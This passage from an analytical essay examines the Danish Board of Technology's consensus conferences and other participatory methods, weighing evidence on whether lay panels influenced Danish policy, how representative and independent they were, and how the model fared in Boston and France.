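| Citizens' hearing | Interested citizens | One day | Ranked list of ideas | Gathering proposals for politicians |
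| Citizens' summit | 200–800 citizens | One day | Votes on prepared options | Setting priorities |
| Interview meeting | 30–35 citizens | Three hours | Questionnaires and group interviews | Complex, little-known topics with an ethical side |
| Expert working group | 5–8 experts | Six to eight months | Report with proposals | Pulling together existing knowledge |
| Hearing for parliament | Members of the Folketing and experts | Half a day to a day | Published record | Issues that may soon need legislation |
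| Future panel | Up to 20 members of the Folketing | 18 months to two years | Four hearings | Long-term policy |

Scenario workshops were the Board's other well-known invention. Andersen and Jæger (1999), in *Scenario workshops and consensus conferences*, explain that citizens in these workshops exchange knowledge and plan with other groups instead of forming a separate panel. The first workshops took place in four Danish towns in 1993 and dealt with urban ecology. A researcher at the Technical University of Denmark wrote several scenarios, each describing a day in the life of a family in the future. The scenarios differed in the role of technology and in who was responsible for solving the problems.

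Participants criticised the scenarios and, without having to choose one of them, worked out a future they would prefer. They then planned how to get there and what might stand in the way. This works only if the right people come, because a plan for a town's waste or energy supply is more useful if the officials and investors who would have to carry it out have helped to write it. The organisers told Wakamatsu that recruiting participants was one of the hardest parts of the job.

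The citizens' jury resembled a consensus conference more closely, but the Board and a group of advisers, rather than the jurors, wrote the questions and chose the experts. The jurors also did not have to agree. In spring 2005, a jury of 16 citizens considered genetically modified plants that could produce medicines or industrial chemicals. Teknologirådet reports that they were mostly positive, provided that the new production did less harm to the environment than existing methods and that the risk assessment covered groundwater. Because the jurors voted, politicians could also see how divided they were, which an agreed text tends to hide.

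In a one-time experiment in November 1996, the Board invited 60 citizens, 60 people who worked with drinking water and 60 politicians to hear five rival plans for keeping the water clean. Each group voted on paper of a different colour. Critics called the result skewed, so the Board commissioned an opinion poll a few months later, which gave the same result. The consensus conference procedure has no check as direct as this on whether participants resemble the public.

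Parliamentary hearings had no lay panel. A Folketing committee requested a hearing, usually on an issue where legislation was approaching, and the Board found the experts. Each expert sent three to five pages beforehand and spoke for only five minutes, leaving most of the time for the politicians' questions. According to Heierbacher, the Board could organise a hearing with one or two months' notice, so hearings could fit the parliamentary timetable much better than consensus conferences.

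Members of the Folketing got used to asking for hearings. By October 2007 the Board's website listed 30 hearings since 1996, more than the total number of known consensus conferences since 1987. In 2005 the Board started six hearings and held one consensus conference. At least five of the 14 projects the Board describes from that year relied on working groups of experts and interested organisations.

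## Did the Danish panels influence policy?

The Folketing's many requests for hearings suggest that members found the Board useful, but they are weak evidence that its lay panels influenced policy, because the panels took no part in hearings. The usual case for the panels rests on two episodes from the 1980s. The Board held a conference on gene technology, and the Folketing then declined to fund gene technology on animals. It held another on irradiated food, and the Folketing then decided against irradiating nearly all foods. That both decisions followed panels suggests influence but doesn't establish it, since parliaments also respond to other things, such as elections and newspaper campaigns.

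A less famous panel, on mapping the human genome, has a better claim to have changed the law.

### What counts as influence

The Board helped write the most careful definition of impact as a partner in TAMI, a European project on the methods and impact of technology assessment. Lars Klüver and eleven others wrote the chapter on impact in the Europäische Akademie's book. They defined impact as any change in what the people involved in a debate about technology know, think or do. They did not propose a way to measure these changes, but the evidence needed for each kind is fairly clear.

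| Kind of impact | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Raising knowledge | Members of parliament learn that employers could use gene tests | What members knew before and after, or signs that they had read the report |
| Forming attitudes | A party starts to discuss the tests, or changes its position on them | Dated statements from before and after, and the party's reasons for the change |
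| Starting action | Parliament passes a law on the tests | Drafts, committee reports and speeches showing what parliament had intended and why that changed |

The paper rated a gain in knowledge as the most likely result and a new law as the least likely. It placed citizen panels mainly in the middle row because they bring people with different interests into one discussion. It argued that a project should not aim for a new law, because organisers can control the quality of a report or a debate but not the later bargaining between parties.

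They also thought it naive to expect assessments to lead visibly to decisions. Earlier studies, based partly on interviews with policy-makers, had found that politicians rarely treat an assessment as instructions. More often it changes how they see a problem, which the researchers called "conceptual use". The finding is plausible, but conceptual use is also a convenient standard for an organisation that has to justify its budget, because it is hard to disprove that a report changed how a politician sees a problem.

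Uptake, meaning decision-makers' use of a panel's conclusions, is easier to document than influence because it leaves traces such as a mention in a debate. But uptake does not prove influence, since a minister may quote a panel in support of a decision he had already made. A panel can also have influence that does not appear in the public record. According to the Europäische Akademie, this happened in Switzerland when the farmers' organisation proposed a partial moratorium on genetically modified organisms. Its representative in parliament said privately that he had got the idea from a lay panel's report, but the farmers did not mention the panel when they announced the proposal.

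### Asking the politicians

The main study of the Danish conferences' effects is *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998). Joss surveyed members of the Folketing by post and interviewed some members in depth. He also reported a representative opinion poll on whether the public was aware of the conferences.

These methods suit the first two rows of the table. A survey can show whether members have heard of the conferences and whether they find them useful. It is much worse at explaining a vote, because members may not remember why they voted as they did, and those who admire the Board are probably more likely to respond. Interviews help somewhat, since the researcher can ask for a specific occasion when a panel mattered.

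Joss concluded that participation should help representative institutions assess technology, and should not replace their own assessment. He also thought it was more likely to be effective where it relates to "a strong and articulate civil society". Denmark had such a society, with unions, consumer groups and adult-education associations that were used to arguing about policy. A lay panel's report therefore reached people with the time and motive to use it.

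If Joss is right about this, much of a panel's influence passes through other organisations. That makes it harder to measure, because a union that takes up a panel's argument might have made the same argument anyway. It also means that a panel with equally good conclusions might achieve less in a country where no organisations are ready to use them.

Horst and Irwin, in *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge*, object to judging deliberation only by its short-term effects on policy. They connect the Danish model with the idea of the *folkelig*, roughly "of the people". Andersen and Jæger similarly describe the purpose of the Danish methods as dialogue between citizens, experts and policy-makers. Many of the Board's founders would have agreed, but a parliament that pays for advice every year may reasonably ask how that advice has affected policy.

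Later research did little to answer whether the panels influenced policy. Blok observed in 2007 that few people had studied empirically how the Board's projects worked. His own study examined how a lay panel challenged economists at the 2003 conference on the value of the environment, but it did not examine the Folketing.

*Publics at the technology table* (Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck, 2001) compared the Danish conference on genetically modified food with conferences on the same subject in Canada and Australia, all held in March 1999. The Danish case shows how difficult it is to credit a panel with a change in policy. The panel asked for strict rules and full information for consumers. In June, Denmark joined France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg in declaring that they would hold up new approvals of genetically modified crops until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing them. The declaration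 closely matched the panel's requests, but a Danish lay panel is unlikely to have persuaded all four of the other governments.

### Gene technology on animals

The Folketing was strict about gene technology before any lay panel met. In the summer of 1986 it passed a law against releasing genetically engineered organisms into the environment, although the environment minister could approve a release "in special cases". According to The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release*, no other country had legislated on the matter.

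After the 1987 conference, parliament decided not to fund gene technology on animals in a research programme. The decision fits the course parliament had set a year earlier with its law on releasing organisms, when the same parties could outvote the government, and they might have reached it without the panel. But that law did not settle whether the state should pay for research on animals, and many members probably had no firm opinion on this narrower question, so the panel could have changed the outcome.

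I think the panel's influence on the programme is plausible but unproven. The standard accounts give only the order of events. The best evidence would be an early draft of the programme that included the animal research, together with a speech in which a member of parliament gave the panel as the reason for removing it.

The decision was also modest, because it refused money in one programme without imposing a ban, and researchers could still look for funds elsewhere. The question was open enough for the Board to hold another conference on genetically engineered animals in 1992. Richard Sclove reports in an essay for the Context Institute that this second panel's conclusions "influenced subsequent legislation", but he does not name the legislation or explain how he knows, and claims about the Danish panels often lack these details.

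### Irradiated food

The Board and the Folketing's research committee organised the irradiation conference, held at Christiansborg from 22 to 24 May 1989. Denmark has kept the policy that followed, which allows irradiation only for dry spices.

In one respect this is a better case than the 1987 conference. The panel and the politicians considered the same question, and a parliamentary committee was involved from the start, so at least some members must have known what the panel thought.

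But Denmark would soon have needed a position on food irradiation anyway. Delegates at an international conference in Geneva had discussed a new European directive on it at the end of 1988, according to *Food Safety Some Current Issues* (1989). Consumer organisations were also campaigning. Anna Bradley of the British Consumers' Association argued that Britain should keep its ban until a test could detect irradiated food. Danish politicians could have heard such arguments without a lay panel.

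The comparison with Norway casts the most doubt on the Danish panel's influence. The UK Parliament's *Food irradiation*, from June 1989, lists the foods that each country had cleared for irradiation. Norway had cleared only spices, while Poland had cleared potatoes and onions and Yugoslavia a long list that included fresh poultry. Norway, a neighbouring country with similar politics, had therefore reached the Danish position without a Danish-style panel. Allowing spices and little else seems to have been an ordinary policy for a cautious government at the time.

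The panel may still have been useful. If members of the Folketing already disliked irradiation, they learned that a group of citizens who had spent days questioning the experts gave them no reason to change their minds. That would count as raising knowledge. It would also have given Danish ministers a finding to cite in European negotiations. Showing that the panel did more would require evidence that a majority had been ready to allow the irradiation of more foods before May 1989.

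### Gene tests and discrimination

In November 1989 the Board held its conference on mapping the human genome. The lay panel warned that gene tests could lead to new kinds of discrimination if employers and insurers used them, or if they affected compensation for injuries at work. Members of the Folketing later took up the problem. A bill that at first covered genetic tests became a law on the use of health tests in general.

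According to the Europäische Akademie's account, members referred directly to the conference as a source of inspiration during the parliamentary negotiations on the law. This is much better evidence of influence than the order of events, because the politicians themselves made the connection, and did so about a specific concern that the panel had raised early.

Even so, the law came more than five years after the conference. The account gives the growth of the problem as the main reason politicians eventually looked into it, which fits poorly with its claim that the conference "directly resulted" in the law. A more cautious reading is that the panel drew attention to a danger and politicians remembered the warning when the danger became more pressing. The law also left out the restrictions on fetal screening that nearly all the panel members had wanted.

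Six members of the research committee had helped plan the conference. According to the account, their involvement made the press aware of the event and led the politicians to see themselves as its main users. This probably increased the panel's influence, but it also means that these politicians were interested in gene tests before the panel met, so some might have pursued the subject anyway.

The TAMI book needed a real project to illustrate each of the 21 roles its partners thought an assessment could play. The partners came from institutes across Europe, including most of the major ones. For "new legislation is passed" they chose this conference, then nearly 15 years old, and called it a "rare but genuine" example of documented long-term impact. If they had to go back that far, new laws cannot have been a common result of technology assessment, with or without lay panels.

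### When politicians did not listen

The 1996 panel on consumption and the environment is one of the Danish model's failures, which accounts of the model seldom dwell on. The panel's main point was a warning about material growth, but no Danish government since then has given up economic growth as an aim, and politicians did not have to explain to the panel why.

The panel's other proposals had more success, though it is unclear how much credit the panel deserves. The Folketing had begun to shift taxes towards resources and pollution in 1993, before the panel asked it to. Denmark joined the Swan labelling scheme soon after the conference, so the panel may have influenced that decision. But the Danish Consumer Council, which co-organised the conference, could also press the government directly.

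If a panel makes many proposals, a few of them will usually be carried out. Listing only those can make almost any panel look influential. A fair test would be to trace what happened to every recommendation in a panel's final document.

Polite interest is also easy to mistake for influence. Two parliamentary committees received the brain research panel well in 2006, but this required nothing of the politicians. The Danish Board of Technology was also sometimes quick to claim an effect. In the report on the 1995 gene therapy conference, it stated that the lay panel had contributed to "the upcoming decisions" in the Folketing, although those decisions had not yet been made.

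### The Board's own list of results

When the Board had to defend its existence, it said little about its lay panels' effect on laws. Its list of results is in the Danish Board of Technology's *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til lovforslag* (2011), a response to the draft bill for its abolition. (The letter carries the date 2 January 2011, but the Board must have written it in 2012, because it refers to events in November 2011.)

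The Board claimed that its energy analyses had led to political action and that its reports on public IT systems had brought better control and large savings. It also claimed that its work on chemicals had led to REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, that the building industry had adopted many of its recommendations, and that a state scheme for innovation partnerships had grown out of one of its projects. It did not name the projects or say how much had been saved.

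Most of these results came from work with experts, interest groups and politicians. None of the 24 known consensus conferences was about energy supply, construction or the management of public IT projects.

On energy, the Board wrote that it had warned early of much more expensive oil and had shown how Denmark could change its energy system at a profit. Its large project on the future Danish energy system ran from 2004 to 2007, according to Ganzevles and van Est's *TA Practices in Europe* (2012). The warning was good, since the price of oil more than tripled between 2004 and the summer of 2008. But the price rise gave politicians a strong reason to act whether or not they had read the Board's analysis. The Board can claim to have had proposals ready when they were needed, which is valuable but doesn't show that they caused politicians to act.

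The claim about public IT is believable but hard to check. For the best-known report, from 2001, an expert group studied why large state IT projects went wrong. The report followed a public scandal over the employment service's new computer system, so ministers already had reason to want better control. Calculating the savings would require an estimate of what later projects would have cost without the Board's advice.

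The Europäische Akademie's book describes a similar study of open-source software in public administration, which matches a report that the Board published in 2002. One seller of commercial software campaigned aggressively against it. The campaign made it difficult for IT professionals to discuss the report calmly, but also convinced more people that the report had hit its target. Some politicians and officials who were already worried about the cost of the usual software and about depending on one supplier used the report to support their case. According to the book, nobody had evaluated the report's direct effect on the use of open-source software. The account is still fairly good evidence of uptake, since it identifies who used the report and why.

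The claim that the Board's work led to REACH, the EU's chemicals law, is the boldest on the list, and the only one with a consensus conference on its subject. A lay panel considered chemicals in food and the environment in 1995. Participedia's *Consensus Conference on Chemical Substances in Food and the Environment* (2020) lists changes in people's knowledge, attitudes and behaviour as the conference's effects, but no change in law. The EU adopted REACH in 2006, after years of negotiation between governments, the European Commission, the European Parliament and the chemical industry. Denmark was among the countries that wanted stricter rules, and the Board may well have helped to shape its position, but that is not enough to show that the Board's work led to the law.

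The Board's project on Denmark's ageing population is a better-documented example than the one it chose. The Board proposed the project in 2001, with a "Future Panel" of 20 members of the Folketing, the Danish parliament. The members took part in four public hearings and then agreed on a list of 24 conclusions and policy options, although not every member supported every option. At the end of 2003 the parliament published the list as a book, which went to all members, counties and municipalities. The president of the parliament then sent a letter urging politicians to address the problem in good time. Afterwards, the city of Odense asked the Board to help arrange three local hearings, and the parliament's social affairs committee asked for a seminar.

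Politicians almost certainly noticed this project, because they had written the conclusions themselves. The Future Panel started with 20 readers in parliament, whereas a lay panel has to persuade politicians to read its document. The account, also in the Europäische Akademie's book, does not show that the project changed a law, but it does show which politicians and public bodies responded and what they did.

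### Why nobody has measured the overall effect

The way the Board chose topics makes its influence especially hard to separate from other causes. It looked for topics that mattered at the time, and it often worked with the parliamentary committee responsible for them. A decision was therefore likely to follow a conference whether or not the final document influenced it. If the Board had chosen topics at random, a decision that followed a conference would be better evidence of influence, but the conferences would have been much less useful.

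Similar offices have the same difficulty. In Ganzevles and van Est's book, the Austrian technology assessment institute reports that one can sometimes link a project directly to a political decision, but usually cannot. Officials who had commissioned one of its studies were satisfied with it but could not say exactly what it had changed in their research programme.

An evaluation can still show something useful about how an institute works without proving that it caused particular laws. The decree that created the Flemish parliament's technology assessment institute in Belgium required an evaluation after five years. The three independent academics who carried it out judged the institute's work to be of high quality and recommended a closer relationship with parliament and a more open way of choosing projects.

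No comparable evaluation measured the Danish Board's overall effect on policy. Reviews were postponed for years, and the 1995 Act then removed the deadline that might have forced parliament to look at the Board's results.

In 2010 and again in 2011, the Danish Board of Technology asked the government's research and innovation agency for an international evaluation. It argued that its legal basis was 15 years old and needed another look. It expected a favourable verdict but thought the evaluators would probably demand some changes. No evaluation had taken place when the government proposed to abolish the Board, and a last attempt to get one in 2012 also failed.

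The Board could have collected some of the evidence itself by asking the parties before each conference what they intended to do about the topic, then asking again a year or two later. This would not have completely isolated the panel's effect, since a party can change its mind for many reasons, but it would have recorded what politicians wanted before the citizens spoke. Those earlier positions are much harder to reconstruct afterwards. By 2010, more than twenty years after the gene technology and irradiation conferences, an evaluator would have had to rely largely on old minutes and the memories of retired politicians.

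## How sound are the panels' conclusions, and who shapes them?

Even a panel that changed a law may have given bad advice. A politician deciding how much weight to give a final document would want to know whether the panel members resembled other Danes, whether they had understood the experts, and whether somebody had steered them towards their conclusions.

### Fourteen volunteers

Suppose the Board had drawn 14 Danes at random and nobody had refused. If half the population held some opinion, between four and ten panel members would probably have held it. A minority making up a tenth of the population would have had no member on nearly a quarter of such panels. The Board tried to pick varied panels, which reduced the problem for traits such as age and region, but not necessarily for opinions.

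In practice most people refuse, and those who volunteered to spend their weekends discussing gene therapy or road pricing were probably more interested in the subject than those who refused.

Figures on who replied to the Danish invitations are hard to find, but an American adaptation of the method shows how politically unbalanced the volunteers can be. *Creating informed public opinion* (Cobb, 2011) examines a forum held in six US cities in March 2008 on using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities, for example with brain implants. The organisers advertised for participants and paid them $500 each. More than 350 people applied, but only 11 were Republicans, although over a quarter of Americans then called themselves Republicans. The organisers tried to attract more Republicans but failed. Of the 89 people they selected, 44 per cent were Democrats and 9 per cent were Republicans, although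 half were women and 65 per cent were white.

The Danish Board of Technology wrote to randomly selected people instead of advertising for panel members. This should have helped broaden the panels, since a letter reaches people who would never answer an advertisement, but recipients could still ignore it.

Defenders of lay panels mostly concede that a panel is not statistically representative, but say that it represents something else. Hennen says its purpose is to simulate informed public opinion. It gives the judgement of a few people who have thought about the subject, whereas an opinion poll gives representative answers from people who may never have done so. A representative sample is also unnecessary for the two aims of the Danish use of lay citizens that Hendriks (2005) describes in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*: to help policy-makers understand the social context of a technology, and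 to stimulate informed public debate.

According to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, a good random sample should in theory show what the whole population would think if it deliberated under similar conditions. *Are voters influenced by the results of a consensus conference?* attributes another argument to the political scientists Mark Warren and John Gastil, that other citizens can trust a panel because being representative makes it impartial and being trained makes it competent. A panel of fourteen volunteers can be well trained, but it is too small to be fully representative, so neither argument fully applies to it.

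The panels are better defended as a way to learn informed citizens' reasons than as a measure of public opinion. A politician could learn from the 1989 panel on the human genome why people who had heard the experts were worried. Fourteen of its 15 members wanted a law against most screening, but this did not mean that 93 per cent of Danes would have wanted one.

The American forum is a rough test of whether a second panel would usually reach the same conclusions as the first, because six groups worked from the same material. Cobb asked members whether the risks of enhancement exceeded the benefits (scored 1), equalled them (2) or fell short of them (3). The group averages ranged from 1.8 to 2.5 beforehand but only from 2.1 to 2.3 afterwards. However, members of different groups had talked to each other online, so the groups were not independent. When Cobb asked members how worried they were,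 the group averages were as far apart at the end as at the start.

### The economists on trial

The Board controlled enough of the preparation that it could push a panel towards a conclusion without editing the final document. The usual reply, which Andersen and Jæger emphasise, is that the citizens set the agenda by writing the questions. Blok examined how this worked at the four-day conference on environmental economics in May 2003. He attended the public sessions, analysed the documents and interviewed the Board's project coordinator by telephone.

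The topic was already political. The centre-right government that took office in 2001 had promised "more environment for money". In 2002 it created an institute for environmental assessment, led by Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician known for disputing environmentalists' claims. The institute relied on cost-benefit analysis, in which economists estimate the monetary value of a benefit such as clean water so that officials can compare that value with the cost of keeping the water clean. Some scientists and left-wing politicians suspected that the government wanted such figures mainly to justify spending cuts.

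The Board asked about the method's strengths and weaknesses to try to avoid a quarrel for or against it. Its introductory material began by assuming that environmental economics would become more influential. Blok does not accuse the Board of bias, but he thinks this framing made outright rejection look unrealistic and helps explain why the panel's answer was, in his words, a "yes but".

Nine of the 19 experts were economists. The panel had separated its scientific questions from those on ethics and culture, so the economists mostly dealt with technique and left morality to other speakers. This division suited the economists because it implied that they supplied neutral facts and politicians added the values afterwards. One economist argued that even a very uncertain number was better than none if the environment was to count in decisions. Several blamed the uncertainty on gaps in natural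 science.

A conservationist objected to turning nature into a commodity, and a member of the Danish Council of Ethics also raised objections, but Blok thought the economists could easily dismiss both as vague. Two other experts challenged the economists more effectively because they could argue on technical grounds. An internationally known natural scientist spoke about dangers that nobody has yet thought to look for and about the case for precaution. The other expert, a sociologist, had worked with the surveys economists use to find out how much people would pay to protect nature.

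The sociologist proposed a discount rate of zero. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which economists reduce future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. Damage worth 100 kroner in fifty years counts as about 9 kroner today at a rate of 5 per cent, about 61 at 1 per cent, and the full 100 at zero. She knew that a zero rate would wreck the economists' calculations, but they had to answer her, and their answers showed that they disagreed about the right rate.

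The panel accepted environmental economics as "a useful practical tool", provided that analysts stated their uncertainties publicly, politicians set the goals, and specialists such as sociologists, psychologists and doctors helped design and check the studies. It also complained that the surveys treated people as consumers more than as citizens. This complaint and some of the panel's ethical concerns came almost word for word from the sociologist's talk.

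According to the coordinator, panel members "lost some respect" for the economists, who seemed unable to listen to the panel's concerns. Some of the economists later said that the citizens would not listen. The panel wanted other scientists to check the economists' work and did not ask for lay people to do it, so it had not rejected expert authority in general.

The Board's framing favoured the economists and probably ruled out outright rejection, but the citizens still leaned towards scepticism. Particular experts seem to have influenced them more than the organisers did, so the choice of experts is very important. The Board invited no ecological economist, who would have questioned the idea of nature as capital, although Denmark had several. Blok admits that nobody can know whether one would have changed the verdict.

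Blok had no access to the panel's private discussions, so he inferred what persuaded its members from what they wrote. The matching phrases are good evidence that the members listened to the sociologist, but they do not show whether she had the best argument or just presented hers best. The conference was also unusual because the panel was judging the experts' own discipline, which probably made the experts more defensive than, for example, a geneticist explaining a test.

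Hennen responds to the charge of steering by arguing that expert committees can be steered too, since whoever appoints the members and words the question can influence the result. He also cites a study by John Dryzek and colleagues of seven citizen panels on genetically modified food, all of which called for more caution than scientists and industry wanted. This is decent evidence that it is hard to get lay panels to simply approve what scientists and industry want, though it does not rule out that someone steered them toward caution.

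### The pressure to agree

Perko (2025), in *The Danish Consensus Conference*, distinguishes the consensus a Danish panel seeks from the result of a majority vote or a negotiation. This consensus is an ideal, and in practice a tired member may accept a sentence just to finish the job late in the evening, with the press due the next day. Hennen grants that the need for a presentable document can tempt organisers and moderators to streamline a discussion, as a case study by Ulrike Felt and Maximilian Fochler suggests.

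Panel members can agree on a text and still hold different views. All six American groups wrote consensus reports, yet at five of the six sites members' private answers on risks and benefits varied more at the end than at the beginning. Danish panels could at least record a member's dissent, as the genome panel did.

Even real agreement might be a bad sign. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued since 2000 that discussion often pushes a group towards a more extreme version of what most members already thought. If ten of fifteen people begin by distrusting a technology, the group will probably hear more arguments against it than for it, whatever their quality. Some of the other five will also give way because they dislike being outnumbered. A panel of volunteers who share an outlook would be especially vulnerable to this.

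Cobb tested this on three questions at each of the six sites. If Sunstein's worry applied, a group that leaned one way at the start should have leaned further that way by the end. One group began exactly in the middle on one question, leaving 17 comparisons. The average moved in the predicted direction in six of them, and none of those shifts was statistically significant. Four of the six were slight increases in hopefulness. The only significant shift on these questions was in Colorado, where the group went from seeing slightly more risk than benefit to seeing slightly more benefit than risk.

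With no more than 14 answers per group, the test could have missed any effect that wasn't large. Cobb also points out that most members didn't already have strong views on nanotechnology, and that the results might have been different for a subject like stem cells. Some of the Danish topics, such as genetic testing of fetuses, were more like stem cells in this respect.

Stronger evidence on divisive subjects comes from a much larger event in 2019, which brought over 500 American voters to Texas for four days of moderated discussion. Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and colleagues studied both the policy differences between Republicans and Democrats and their dislike of each other in *Is deliberation an antidote to extreme partisan polarization?* (2021), and found that deliberation reduced polarisation. Fishkin still makes this case in *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive* (2025), though he is a leading promoter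 of such events.

Those voters had balanced briefing papers and trained moderators, as Danish panels did, but they answered questionnaires individually and did not have to write anything together. The result therefore shows that moderated discussion need not push people to extremes, though it provides little evidence about the added pressure of having to agree on a text. Cobb's small groups are a closer comparison for that.

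Horst and Irwin trace the Danish ideal of consensus to the teachings of N.F.S. Grundtvig, a nineteenth-century priest, poet and politician who inspired Denmark's folk high schools. Grundtvig wanted Danes to become a people through open conversation about their common life, and he trusted farmers to understand that life better than professors did. In this tradition, an expert is tied to one field, while a layperson can speak for the common good. Consensus means taking the whole community's point of view, and people can argue fiercely before they reach it.

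This reading helps explain why so few citizens seemed enough. If Danes share a culture and a sense of "we", any thoughtful group of them can draw on it, and sampling error matters less. But the assumption is weak where people do not share that background, and Horst and Irwin acknowledge that it can look exclusionary to minorities. Even in Denmark, a shared culture did not always produce agreement. The Council of Ethics, an expert body that was also supposed to reach consensus, often reported its members' disagreements instead.

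Horst and Irwin discuss critics who would abandon the ideal of consensus. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe considers conflict unavoidable in a democracy and distrusts attempts to remove it through discussion. Felt and the sociologist Brian Wynne ask why a consensus should be more useful to policy-makers than an account of where people still disagree. Horst and Irwin take neither side. Their argument is about political culture and cannot establish whether a particular panel suppressed its disagreements.

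Felt and Wynne ask a good question, because a minister who reads that a panel accepts gene therapy under strict rules would also benefit from knowing that five members nearly refused.

### Did the panels understand the science?

Lars Klüver, who ran the conferences, told Visscher that lay people "don't really have a problem" understanding complicated technology. One would expect him to think so, but other evidence mostly supports him. Hennen cites evaluations of panels in several European countries, which found that lay people could handle expert knowledge rationally and use it to justify their own positions. Their attitudes sometimes changed. *Effects of participation* (Mayer, de Vries and Geurts, 1996) reports one of the more ambitious evaluations, a quasi-experiment on a consensus conference about human genetics research.

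Cobb asked the American participants six multiple-choice questions before and after the forum, and 71 people answered both times. The average rose from 4.0 correct answers to 5.3. He also scored the answers on a second scale, from −6 to 12, which gave no credit for admitted guesses, gave extra credit for confident correct answers and deducted points for confident wrong ones. The average on that scale rose from 3.7 to 9.0. Participants had learned some facts and become much more confident in what they knew.

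The test was fairly easy, since participants already knew four of the six answers, and it covered matters such as what "nanotechnology" means. Someone who knows that can still misjudge a study of nanotechnology's risks. Cobb was also not a complete outsider, because he had written the forum's official report, *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (2008), with Hamlett and Guston. He nonetheless reported that knowledge scores did not explain people's opinions or how those opinions changed. Many participants changed their minds, but the learning he measured may not have been the reason.

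The forum also had no comparison group, so the 61-page briefing document might have taught people as much without any discussion. Separating the effects of reading and discussion takes a much bigger study. *Effectiveness of Public Deliberation Methods for Gathering Input Healthcare* (2015) compared 961 Americans who deliberated about health care with 377 who only read the material. A Danish consensus conference had one panel and no comparison group.

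A knowledge test also measures what the panel members know, not the quality of the document they write. Independent expert reviews of the Danish final documents are hard to find. The main check was the experts' corrections on the last day. These were useful but quick, and they came from people who had testified and might have had a stake in the result.

The 2003 document is reasonably sound where one can check it. The panel correctly wrote that environmental economists disagreed about the discount rate, which was an important point. Its ethical objections were similar to ones philosophers had long debated. But this is one document, on a subject where much of the criticism concerned values.

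Some critics have the opposite worry, that citizens who learn from experts lose their authentic lay point of view. Hennen replies that the most authentic layperson in this sense would know nothing about the subject and would depend on experts completely. He is right that giving up a mistaken belief is no loss. The danger is that citizens learn from too narrow a range of experts, which again depends on whom the organisers invite.

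### Faults of the method and faults of management

Hennen recommends separating the limits of a participatory procedure from the mistakes of those who manage it. The panel's small size is a limit of the procedure, because 14 people can write a document together and 500 cannot. Its dependence on experts is another, because its members start out knowing little and have only a few days to learn.

Some self-selection is unavoidable because organisers cannot force people to take part, but payment and repeated invitations might bring in some who would otherwise stay at home. The organisers control the choice of experts and reading material, and a different planning group could have given the 2003 panel an ecological economist and a less leading introduction.

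The Board designed its method to seek consensus, though it could have softened that aim by publishing minority opinions or taking a vote, as it did in its citizens' juries. The limited evidence on accuracy is the easiest fault to blame on management, because a short test before and after each conference and a review of each final document by a few outside specialists would have cost little compared with the conference itself.

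## What happened when other countries used lay panels?

In *Between Consensus and Citizens*, Marris and Joly (1999) count at least 19 consensus conferences held outside Denmark by the end of 1999. Twelve dealt with genetic technologies, and ten of those with genetically modified (GM) organisms in food and farming. The Board had held its first conference on gene technology in 1987, when much of the technology was still in the laboratory. Most of the foreign conferences took place after 1995, when American farmers were starting to grow GM crops on a large scale and sell them abroad. Marris and Joly suspect that foreign governments turned to citizens because their usual procedures had failed to settle a public dispute, rather than because they had suddenly become enthusiastic about participation.

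The Danish procedure was easy to copy because the Board had written it down, but its connection with the Folketing was harder to reproduce. *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel* (Guston 1998) notes that the Dutch parliament did not initiate the first Dutch conference, on GM animals in 1993, but that its technology assessment office passed on the results. Other panels had to find readers for their results themselves.

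### Boston, 1997

The first American consensus conference on the Danish model met at Tufts University, near Boston, from 2 to 4 April 1997. Its subject was "Telecommunications and the Future of Democracy". The organisers included a Tufts education programme, Richard Sclove's Loka Institute and a technology magazine, and the National Science Foundation was among the sponsors. The event cost about $64,000. Congress had closed the OTA 18 months earlier, and no other federal body had asked for the panel's advice.

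Student volunteers phoned about 1,000 random numbers and found 125 people who might take part. This did not produce a varied enough group, so staff recruited six of the 15 members through posters and community organisations. The panel questioned 16 experts, seven of them from companies, and wrote a four-page statement. The panel wanted protection for personal privacy on the internet, a role for communities in making telecommunications policy, and a share of high-tech companies' earnings for communities and non-profit organisations.

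Guston, who taught public policy at Rutgers University, evaluated the panel with his graduate students and published the results in a 1999 journal article. Seven to nine months after the event, the students interviewed 37 people by telephone, including 14 of the panel members and nearly all the experts and organisers. They also received 12 replies to questions posted on two email lists. Guston looked for four kinds of effect.

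| Kind of effect | Where he looked | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Actual impact | Laws, budgets, regulations | None |
| General thinking | Policy-makers and other influential people outside the panel | Almost nothing on telecommunications, but some interest in citizen panels at federal agencies and foundations |
| Training of knowledgeable people | Experts and organisers | Three of 20 learned something about telecommunications, 11 of 20 about citizen participation |
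| Lay knowledge | Panel members and the wider public | Nine of 14 members learned "a lot" or "some" about telecommunications, but few outsiders heard of the panel |

The panel had no effect on policy partly because its members did not try to have one. The staff told them which decisions were coming up in Washington, but they chose to discuss other things. Congress had passed a major telecommunications act the year before, and the panel's statement was too general to help regulators, who were now working out the details. The panel was easier to ignore because it was free to set its own agenda, which is usually considered a strength of the Danish model.

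The organisers also had few contacts in government. They failed to get Vice President Al Gore or the head of the federal telecommunications agency to take part. A former Tufts student who worked at the National Security Council later hand-delivered a copy of the statement to Gore's office. An aide to the local congressman sat on the steering committee but thought the report was badly timed. Guston's students interviewed three congressional aides who had received it, and none reported passing it beyond their own office.

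Guston's negative finding is more convincing than his positive ones, because the people he interviewed had good reason to mention any law or regulation they had influenced, and nobody named one. The evidence of learning is weaker because it relies on their recollections, with no test before or after. All 14 panel members said they would very probably take part again, but only four felt better able to influence public policy.

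Guston concluded that a panel needs a client, meaning somebody with power who wants the advice and can use it. Once organisers had proved that the concept worked, he wrote, carrying on without seeking an impact would be "a cruel hoax on the participants". Congress partly met this need in 2003, when it passed a law that named consensus conferences as one way to consider the ethical and social side of nanotechnology, but it did not oblige itself to answer a panel. The six-city forum on human enhancement followed in 2008, eleven years after the Boston panel had served as a proof of concept. Philbrick and Barandiaran (2009), in *The National Citizens' Technology Forum*, argue that the forum, the first nationwide American conference, serves as a proof of concept.

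### France, 1998

Unlike the Boston panel, the French panel had official backing. The government announced the conference, and parliament's technology assessment office, OPECST, organised it.

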